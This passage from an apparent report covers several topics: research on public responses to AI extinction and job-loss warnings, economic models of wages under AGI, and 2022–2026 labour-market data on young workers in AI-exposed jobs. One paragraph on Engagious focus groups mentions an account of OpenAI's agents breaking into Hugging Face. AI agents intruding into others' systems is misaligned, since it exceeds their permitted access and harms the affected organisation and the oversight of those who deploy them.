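A ministry with ten AI specialists has to divide them between bias and extinction risk, whereas a survey respondent can rate both as serious. Institutions could therefore neglect present harms even if no voter cared less about them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence that warnings of extinction don't distract individuals from present harms, but consider it an open question whether such warnings divert regulators' attention, funding and expertise.

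The evidence on institutions is mixed and mostly anecdotal. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came out when public interest in extinction risk was high, yet it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well. On 1 November ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit that week, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with extreme dangers. The organisers said other international bodies were already handling the everyday ones. A House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That advice doesn't show that policymakers had been distracted.

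Nobody can rerun 2023 without the extinction warnings to see what governments would have done. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about money. Critics connect the spread of extinction talk with investment in generative AI, which grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT could easily have caused both. Even if the warnings did attract investment, some of it could pay for work on present harms. These objections are reasonable, although one of the philosophers who raised them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. They show only that the critics haven't proved their case. A few government officials may still have spent scarce time on the wrong problem, and an online experiment would never detect that.

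### Whether the speaker's motive matters

A financial motive doesn't make a warning false. A fire-alarm salesman may be right that a building is a fire hazard, and an inspector can check by looking at the wiring. But most people can't inspect an AI system and have to rely on what others tell them, which is why the speaker's motive matters.

A speaker's motive matters because it affects how likely they would be to give a warning even if the danger weren't real. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that an AI executive would be 60% likely to warn about it if it were real and 40% likely if it weren't. On hearing the warning, she should raise her estimate to about 14%. If the executive would be equally likely to give the warning in both cases, because it is good for business, she should stay at 10%. So suspecting that a warning is marketing is a reason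 to ignore it. It is a reason to think the danger less likely only if executives warn more often when the danger isn't real, and I know of no critic who has shown that.

The marketing charge also fits some speakers better than others. Swoboda and colleagues note that many academics, politicians and philanthropists with no AI product to sell signed the 2023 statement. Financial interests can also favour reassurance over warnings. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, which also sells AI, argued that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. Anyone who discounts Altman's warnings because of his job should discount Clegg's reassurance for the same reason.

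### From belief to action

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a change of belief, which may not be enough to produce the action that people who warn about AI usually want. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him afterwards and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies continued largely unimpeded.

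Among the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares could match across both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, so this 20-point rise was a move of only one range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 didn't change them. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject had the largest average rise, at 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

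The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the social pressure of being in the room with the person who had just made them. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and about half of the roughly 180 people there are missing from the matched sample. Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. The results are believable for that audience on that evening, but they are weak evidence about the public and don't show whether anyone did anything afterwards.

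Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, used a much stronger design to study action, though their messages were about jobs. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read either nothing or a statement by an imaginary politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

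In the group that read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Participants could then say whether they would sign a petition on Change.org, and 45% of those who had read nothing said yes. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on this share, while the optimistic and balanced statements each lowered it by about three points, mostly among people with no clear view beforehand.

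Even willingness to sign was a poor predictor of behaviour. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, and about 3% did. The polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures, but hardly by enough to explain so large a gap. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy views. A politician who repeats a message for months might have more effect than one who delivers it once.

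The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is broader than its results, since the pessimistic statement did not reduce anything. It is a discussion paper that has not been peer-reviewed. The Italian province of Bolzano funded it, and the researchers declare no competing interests.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), by a group that wants the public to demand AI regulation, compares jobs with extinction more directly. In October 2025, the study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each participant did this 15 times, seeing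 each message about three times.

Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth. The method forces people to choose, which makes it a better test of priorities than a rating scale. But it measures only relative appeal, so last place doesn't show that messages about extinction have no effect or put people off. With three messages per theme, wording could also matter a lot. One line about an AI therapist that left its user doubting reality pulled down the average for mental health.

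The researchers come from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State. They take extinction seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see that theme come last. But they do have a strategy to defend. They want campaigners to begin with jobs and children and then push for safety testing, audits and liability rules, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that this strategy could stall at something like an age limit for chatbots. Another difficulty is that people in their focus groups who worried about their jobs often saw retraining as their own responsibility, not a political matter.

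Hoes and Gilardi's results are consistent with this message test because the two teams measured different things. A headline can raise someone's estimate of the danger and still leave her more likely to write to her representative about jobs. Whether she acts depends on how likely and how bad she thinks the outcome is, and on whether she thinks a letter would help. The Minnesota truck driver who felt powerless over AI's future would not become an activist just because someone raised his estimate of the danger.

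### Why extinction messages might fall flat

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why warnings about extinction did poorly in the message test. People avoid thinking about their own death and reject messages that remind them of it. They underestimate exponential growth, so a rapid rise in AI's abilities sounds unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. Psychologists have evidence for each tendency in other settings, but the test didn't isolate any of them, and the researchers say they are inferring.

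A simpler explanation is that many people find extinction unlikely. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, whichever headlines they had read. People who think a danger is unlikely have a good reason to choose a different message, whether or not they fear death.

How much personal relevance matters is also uncertain. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the pessimistic statement increased demand for political intervention without changing how likely participants thought they were to lose their own jobs. Participants seem to have been worried about society in general. Personal relevance may still matter for getting people to act, which is harder than getting them to agree.

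According to construal level theory, people think about psychologically distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, so a danger should feel more pressing if it is due soon. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024, as described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. One group was given 2026 as the date, another 2030 and the third 2060. A control group got no date.

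Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, whereas the 2026 date should have raised it most if distance in time were the main obstacle. None of the dates meaningfully changed support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their explanation also points to a problem with the design, because changing the date changes both how near the danger is and how credible the forecast sounds. The differences between the three dated groups were also small. The experiment is decent evidence that an early date alone doesn't alarm people about their jobs. Menon and Zhang didn't ask about extinction, and many people might find a date of 2026 more believable now than they did in early 2024.

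If credibility is the obstacle, a real example might work better than a forecast. The research firm Engagious came across this possibility partly by accident, according to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In July 2026 it played conservative and liberal focus groups a script citing warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, and participants recorded their reactions as they listened. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it reports that participants then found catastrophic risk much more plausible.

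These were small group discussions with no random assignment, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds. It was also looking for a message that would build support for safety rules, and it found one. Still, its July groups supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so winning that support may not require fear of extinction. Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident before, which may be one reason national polls show no clear jump in fear over that summer.

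## Economic models of work under superintelligence

The message tests suggest that warnings about jobs move people to act more than warnings about extinction do, but that doesn't make the jobs warning true. With no past cases to judge it by, economists state assumptions about what machines can do and work out what employers would then pay people. The results are only as good as the assumptions, but they show which assumptions the jobs warning depends on.

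### How automation changes a job

Most of these models treat a job as a bundle of tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker's pay depends on how many other people can do the remaining tasks and how much of that work customers want.

*Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) describes a comparison by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both used to spend much of their time spotting discrepancies, compiling tables and doing arithmetic, until computers took over this work. Wages rose for accounting clerks, who kept the harder part of their job, which fewer people can do, but fell for inventory clerks, who lost the part that had set them apart from other applicants.

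Employment depends just as much on demand. If cheaper bookkeeping leads firms to buy a lot more of it, they may hire more clerks even though each set of accounts takes less labour. If firms want the same amount, they need fewer clerks.

### The wage ceiling

Now suppose a machine can do every task in a job as well as the person who holds it, and the computing power needed to replace one hour of her work costs *c* dollars. If her hourly wage, *w*, is higher than *c*, her employer saves money by switching to the machine, and so would any other employer. She can therefore keep working only if *w* ≤ *c*, even if an hour of her work brings in far more than *c*.

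In an illustrative case, an hour of work costs $50 whether a person or a machine does it, and the machine's cost falls fivefold every year. That cost is a ceiling on the worker's wage, so the most an employer will pay her is $10 after one year, $2 after two and 40 cents after three. After about 14 months the ceiling drops below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The employer then can't legally pay her as little as the machine costs, so she loses her job. Without a minimum wage she could keep it at $2 an hour, though few people would. The models in this section have no minimum wage, and pay in them falls until everyone who wants work has it. They therefore produce low wages, while people in the public debate expect unemployment, but both outcomes result from the same ceiling.

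The calculation assumes perfect substitution, meaning that neither the employer nor the customer cares who did the work. If customers will pay $20 an hour more for a person, the ceiling is *c* plus $20. The calculation also assumes that suppliers can expand computing power to meet demand. If they can't, businesses will bid against one another for it, and *c* will be whatever the highest bidder offers, even if the chips cost little to make. For physical work, *c* also includes the cost of a robot, so the ceiling on a plumber's wage might stay high long after the ceiling on an accountant's had fallen.

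### Korinek and Suh on the way to AGI

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh model what happens to wages before machines can do everything. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs for them. Adding up a column of numbers ranks near the bottom, while walking over rough ground ranks much higher, even though people find it easy. As computing advances, machines can do tasks steadily higher in the ranking. Either people or machines can do the tasks machines have reached, but only people can do the ones above.

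The tasks complement one another, so a lot more of one is not much use without more of the others. At first this helps workers. A restaurant with machines that can cook any number of meals needs more waiters and will pay them more. But the cooks who lost their jobs also become waiters, and people keep crowding into whatever work remains. Eventually there are more people than the remaining tasks can use, so some have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

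Labour stops being scarce once the automated share of tasks reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of work that machines could do and *L* is the amount that people could do. If the two amounts are equal, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks. If machines could do ten times as much work as people, it happens at about 91%. In Korinek and Suh's example of the ten-to-one case, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then start to plunge at about 83% and fall by about 85%. Because wages in that economy keep rising until just before the collapse, a long run of rising wages is weak evidence against the jobs warning.

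That example holds the amount of machinery fixed. In the four main scenarios, people also invest in more machines, which makes labour scarcer and raises wages.

| Scenario | How far machines take over tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Each year, 1% of the tasks still left to people | Rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
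| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Output grows by about 2% a year under business as usual and by 18% a year once growth steadies in the AGI scenarios. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages in these scenarios settle at a little over a third of their starting level while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income shrinks from 66% towards zero. The 20-year and 5-year dates come from a 2023 estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, and Korinek and Suh assign the scenarios no probabilities.

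Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) distinguishes the scenarios mainly by the distribution of task complexity. If some tasks will always be too complex for machines, wages can keep rising. Superintelligence combined with capable robots would leave no such tasks. Superintelligence without those robots would probably most closely match the "bout of automation" scenario, because machines would quickly take over office work but leave much physical work to people.

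Even an endless supply of human tasks may not keep wages rising. When Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, to their model, wages under business as usual peaked after about ten years, and labour stopped being scarce after 25 years. When they instead automated research, technology improved so fast that wages rose without limit. They did not combine the two effects in one model, so their work leaves open whether wages would stay low after full automation.

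### Restrepo on the economy after AGI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts from an economy that already has AGI and keeps adding computing power to run it. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too, but it can grow without more supplementary work. In the model, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people couldn't keep up with growth in the rest of the economy.

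People can still work alongside the machines or in supplementary jobs, but they can't earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. This is the same wage ceiling as before, but in Restrepo's economy it stops falling, because computing power always has other valuable uses that keep its price, and therefore wages, above zero. The $50 for an hour's work would eventually level off instead of continuing to lose four-fifths of its value each year. In the model, that level could still be too low to live on.

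Labour's share of income goes to zero because output grows with computing power and wages don't. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, which comes to at most about 10<sup>28</sup> for all of humanity. He puts the world's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup> today and at up to 10<sup>54</sup> in the very long run. By these rough figures, today's computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, which is far too few to replace everyone, even with perfect software.

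Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than they were before AGI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce things the old way and earn the old wage. The argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the owners of machines for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AGI to help expand the supply of both.

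His conclusion is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two models compare AGI with different starting points. Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy with no automation, so workers lose only what they had gained from working alongside machines. That gain is a large part of what people earn today, so Restrepo's guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It also covers only the sum of all wages, so people with some skills could still lose heavily.

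Which workers lose out also depends on the route to AGI. Restrepo finds that if computing power is scarce, machines take over work gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and software is the obstacle, each breakthrough can replace a whole group of workers at once, while workers whose tasks can't yet be automated earn large but temporary wage premiums.

### Comparative advantage and the horse

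A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still pays him to type, because an hour at the keyboard would cost her an hour of legal fees. Economists call this comparative advantage. Smith (2024) applied it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose a machine can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs and can do bookkeeping ten times as fast as a person. To replace an hour of human bookkeeping, it has to give up six minutes of drug design, worth $100. A bookkeeper who charges less than $100 an hour will find work, even though the machine is better at both jobs.

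One reader objected that computing would become exponentially cheaper. Smith replied on his blog, Noahpinion, that a lower physical cost doesn't lower the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use. He is right, but the opportunity cost may not stay high. If companies build so many machines that another hour of drug design is worth only $10, the same six minutes cost $1, and the bookkeeper can't charge more than that. She still has a comparative advantage and people will still trade with her, but she can't live on what she earns. Smith's repost of the essay two years later included a clarification that he had called plentiful, well-paid jobs possible, not certain.

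His optimism therefore depends on whether people keep finding valuable new uses for computing power as fast as companies add more of it. Dwarkesh Patel raised this question on his podcast in June 2026 with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of the research institute Epoch AI. Patel pointed out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, because better AI models have made it more useful. But the cost of computing has fallen steadily for decades. Trammell described this trend, known as Moore's law, as the value of computation halving every 18 months because people run out of uses for it. A few years of high chip rents don't outweigh decades of falling prices, but they show that the trend can reverse for a while.

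People who warn against relying on comparative advantage usually cite the horse. The United States had over 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses must still have had a comparative advantage in some kinds of hauling after tractors and lorries arrived, but the work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

Matthew Barnett makes the same argument about people in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. In an economy of people alone, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because some workers starve and the shortage of labor pushes wages back up. Machines that can replace people remove this floor, since they need only energy and hardware. Their owners could also bid up the price of land until a person's wage no longer bought enough food. Barnett expects innovation to hold this off for some time, but not forever, because productivity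 can't keep growing indefinitely. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10<sup>129</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within a century. The reasoning about land is sound if machines can do everything, but the odds are one person's judgment.

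### Work that machines might leave to people

Bottlenecks are a good reason for optimism while machines can do most tasks but not all, because people who can do the remaining tasks become more valuable. This protection ends when machines can do the last essential task, so for intellectual work it can't last long after superintelligence arrives.

Supplementary work might stay human for longer. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. Fortune (2026) reported his view more strongly, as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Pay for these jobs would still be limited, because employers would leave them to people only if people did them for less than the machines would cost.

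Demand for human service is a stronger reply, since it doesn't depend on people being better at anything. Imas expects spending to shift towards what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) gives his example of Starbucks, which could automate its cafes but decided it had gone too far with automation and began hiring more baristas per store. In an experiment he described to Patel, people paid much more for a one-off art print by a person than for one by an AI. When he told buyers there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, while the price of the AI print didn't change. This suggests that buyers valued a connection with the artist, which a print run of 500 weakens.

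This is also Imas's answer to the horse analogy. Nobody cared whether a horse had pulled the cart, so an engine could replace it without making the delivery worth less. A patient may care whether a person tells her the diagnosis, even if machines did everything else. Imas acknowledges that economists don't yet know how many jobs are like this or how much more people would pay to have a human do them.

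Trammell objects that new goods keep competing with human service for people's money. A Mongolian economist thinking about automation in 1400 might have predicted that people would soon have all the yurts and yogurt they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found a huge range of new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Restrepo also doubts that people will always prefer human service, whatever the alternative. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have a superhuman team that never tired and was always available. Human service could therefore survive superintelligence but employ only a small part of the workforce.

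### Jobs that don't come apart

The economist Luis Garicano accepts for the sake of argument that AI will soon do many office tasks, but denies that the jobs will disappear. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, he writes that employers buy bundles of tasks, so the effect on jobs depends on the cost of separating one task from the rest. Booking a flight was easy to separate from a travel agent's other work, and employment at American travel agencies is now more than 60% below its peak. The remaining agents sell planning and advice. Their weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, although some of that rise may come from low-paid agents leaving the trade.

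An accountant's job is harder to split, because she interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit and takes legal responsibility for it. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, show in a two-task model that AI can make such a worker more productive without displacing her. But *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* finds that automation can preserve the top job while eliminating the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. That is compatible with Amodei's forecast about entry-level work, and Garicano agrees that the disruption to junior careers is real.

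His argument works well for AI that can do only part of a job. Once a machine can do the whole bundle of tasks, the employer no longer has to separate them. The remaining reasons to employ a person are authority and liability. Garicano points out that people can't sue an AI system and boards can't fire one, so a person has to decide disputes inside a firm and take the blame. He concedes that AI could in principle acquire this standing. Lawmakers will decide whether it does, and they could reserve these jobs for humans even after superintelligence. But one person might answer for the work of a thousand machines, so this wouldn't necessarily create many jobs.

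### Slow adoption

Companies often take decades to adopt a machine that already works. Imas told Patel that telephone companies needed about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to replace their operators. Most of the operators found other work, but it paid less. A delay of that length gives people time to retire or retrain, but it doesn't raise the wage ceiling. Superintelligence might shorten the delay by doing much of the planning and redesign that slows companies down today.

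Imas thinks a slow "drip" of losses could be one of the worst political outcomes. Governments treat a sudden rise of two or three percentage points in unemployment as an emergency, but can easily ignore people who move gradually into worse-paid jobs over 20 years.

A government could also slow automation. Korinek and Suh found that a well-chosen limit would keep wages growing even when full automation was possible. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had.

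### Losing a job and losing an income

Wages make up about 60% of income today, and the rest goes to the owners of buildings, machines, land and companies. In an economy that produces $100, workers would therefore receive about $60. If AGI raised output to $1,000 and cut total wages to $20, owners would receive $980. If everyone owned an equal share, everyone would be far richer and nobody would need a job. But if only some people were owners, those who owned nothing would have a third of their former income. The machines and the wages are the same in both cases, so we can't use a model of the labour market to predict which one will happen.

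Restrepo mentions that governments could spread the income by paying everyone a universal income out of the gains, or by treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. People might receive the same amount either way, but Zuckerberg's word "dole" suggests a payment that someone else can reduce. The question of whether people could still defend their share once nobody needed their labour is part of the debate about losing control of the future.

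Sharing the gains from AI is hardest if it replaces many workers before it makes the economy much richer. If a machine costs only slightly less than the programmer it replaces, the programmer loses a salary and the economy gains almost nothing. Trammell told Patel that he thinks this is possible but unlikely to last, because technology able to replace so many people would probably also make output grow fast. Even if output does grow fast, a government can tax only the owners and data centres within its reach, and many countries have few of either.

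## What labour-market data show so far

Economists can measure only the effects on work of today's AI systems, which are much weaker than superintelligence. Even so, the jobs warning has the start of a track record, which the extinction warning lacks. US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026 from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. But AI could harm particular groups of workers without raising the national rate, so economists have also looked for effects within those groups.

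### How economists look for an effect

Because researchers can't randomly assign AI to occupations, most compare occupations by AI exposure, meaning how far a job's tasks overlap with what AI can do. They measure how employment in more and less exposed occupations has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If employment in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any difference in growth is the effect of AI.

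Suppose employment rises by 2% among bookkeepers and by 10% among roofers. Roofers hardly use AI, so their growth is a guess at how much bookkeeping employment would have grown without it. AI is therefore estimated to have cut bookkeepers' employment growth by eight percentage points. A recession that hits both trades equally doesn't affect this estimate. But if storms have created extra work for roofers, the estimate overstates the jobs lost to AI.

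Several changes of this kind happened around the time ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022. Technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic stopped hiring. Many offices had also moved to remote work, which may make employers less willing to take on beginners. These changes probably affected office workers more than roofers, and office workers are also the most exposed to AI.

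People in highly exposed jobs may also not use AI. A paralegal's employer can ban it, for example. Grouping users with non-users tends to hide any effect AI has, while the other changes since 2022 can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known American evidence comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company. In November 2025, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones. In August 2026, they put the gap at 19% in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), but found no general loss of jobs.

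The 19% decline is relative to employment in the less exposed occupations. For every 100 people aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. For every 100 in the less exposed occupations, there were 110. The more exposed group was therefore 21 short of the 110 it would have reached if it had kept pace, a gap of 19%. About half of that shortfall is lost jobs, and the rest is growth that didn't happen. The gap would also have been 19% if the more exposed group had stayed at 100, with no jobs lost, while the other group grew to about 123.

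By the simple comparison above, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The economists' earlier figure of 16% can't be compared with the 19%, because it came from a statistical model that allowed for changes affecting whole firms.

In the revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed occupations, employment grew by about 10%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses hardly affect the total.

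The number of young people in exposed jobs fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay changed little. A vacancy that never opens may be as bad as a layoff for a graduate looking for a first job, but layoff counts don't include it.

The economists also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young workers lost ground mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over. One possible reason is that AI is good at textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at knowledge gained through practice.

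### How much of the gap AI explains

To test other explanations, the economists compared otherwise similar occupations. The table shows how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Other differences between occupations that the estimate allows for | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
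| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, although the interest-rate measure uses data from before 2020 and may not reflect how the 2022 increases affected office work. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result, so over-hiring in technology can't be the main cause. Adjusting for education has the largest effect, halving the gap. After adjusting for interest rates, remote work and education together, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

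It isn't clear whether estimates of AI's effect on jobs should adjust for workers' education. If AI replaces the knowledge that degrees teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect they are meant to measure. But if graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, leaving out the adjustment exaggerates AI's role. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without it as a range.

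The timing gives some support to both sides. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic level relative to other occupations. A mere correction should have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years. It was also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most. But exposed occupations were already losing ground before ChatGPT came out, and other researchers have found signs of the same early decline.

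ADP's clients also may not resemble the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll records but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The smaller gap could easily be due to chance. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. The rest is unresolved, so the 19% figure is more reliable for ADP's clients than for the United States as a whole.

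Other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. Overall, the evidence that fewer young people are getting exposed office jobs is fairly good. The evidence that AI is one of the causes is weaker but still decent, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the fall is due to AI.

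### Graduates in America, Denmark and Sweden

If young people were failing to find any work, this should be most visible in summer, when graduates start looking. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate to examine people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. They found no spike in unemployment from June to August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

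Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one, whom the official rate leaves out. Including them raised the graduate unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate still did not increase significantly in 2026.

This result is compatible with the ADP figures. A graduate who can't get hired as a junior programmer may take a job in a shop. The government survey then counts her as employed, but exposed occupations have one fewer young worker than if she had been hired. The growth of less exposed jobs in the ADP records fits this explanation. The survey of about 60,000 households also includes few recent graduates, so it could miss a small rise in their unemployment. Fairlie and Wu's finding is good evidence against a surge in graduate unemployment, but not against graduates settling for worse jobs.

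The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard measured AI use directly in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of AI chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found no significant effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. The result is precise, and their measure of AI use is much better than an exposure score. But the data stop in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could work alone for hours. The survey also covered people who already had jobs, whereas the American losses fall on people who were not hired.

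The Swedish figures look worse. Social Europe published an analysis of 369 occupations by LO, the Swedish Trade Union Confederation. Between November 2022 and July 2026, the number of people registered as unemployed rose by 45% in white-collar occupations and fell by 6% in blue-collar ones, whereas earlier Swedish downturns hit blue-collar workers hardest. Among white-collar occupations, the increase was about 10% in the second-lowest quartile of AI exposure, 41% in the second-highest and 47% in the highest.

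These are increases in the number of unemployed people, not shares of the workforce. If 3% of white-collar workers had been unemployed at the start, a 45% rise would take the figure to only about 4.4%. Vacancies also fell by 28% in blue-collar occupations, which AI can hardly explain, so an ordinary downturn must account for some of the weakness. The difference between the top two quarters is also small, whereas a strong AI effect should be clearest among the most exposed. LO's researchers say their figures don't show that AI caused the rise.

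### Few layoffs and slow hiring

The official US unemployment rate leaves out many people without work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) explains that people generally count as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. The rate can therefore fall because people give up looking.

The labour force shrank by about 1.04 million in the year to November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. Economists suggest retirements and tighter immigration as reasons. Even if all 1.04 million were counted as unemployed, the unemployment rate would be only about 4.6%. In November there were also fewer people who wanted work but weren't in the labour force.

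There was no surge in layoffs either. The Straits Times reports that first-time claims for unemployment benefit had just dropped to their lowest level in more than 57 years. But payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, even though employers had 7.7 million openings in October.

The usual source for AI-related layoffs is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in the *Challenger Report*, put the total for November at 75,321, the most since May. Employers attributed 28% of these cuts to AI, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026).

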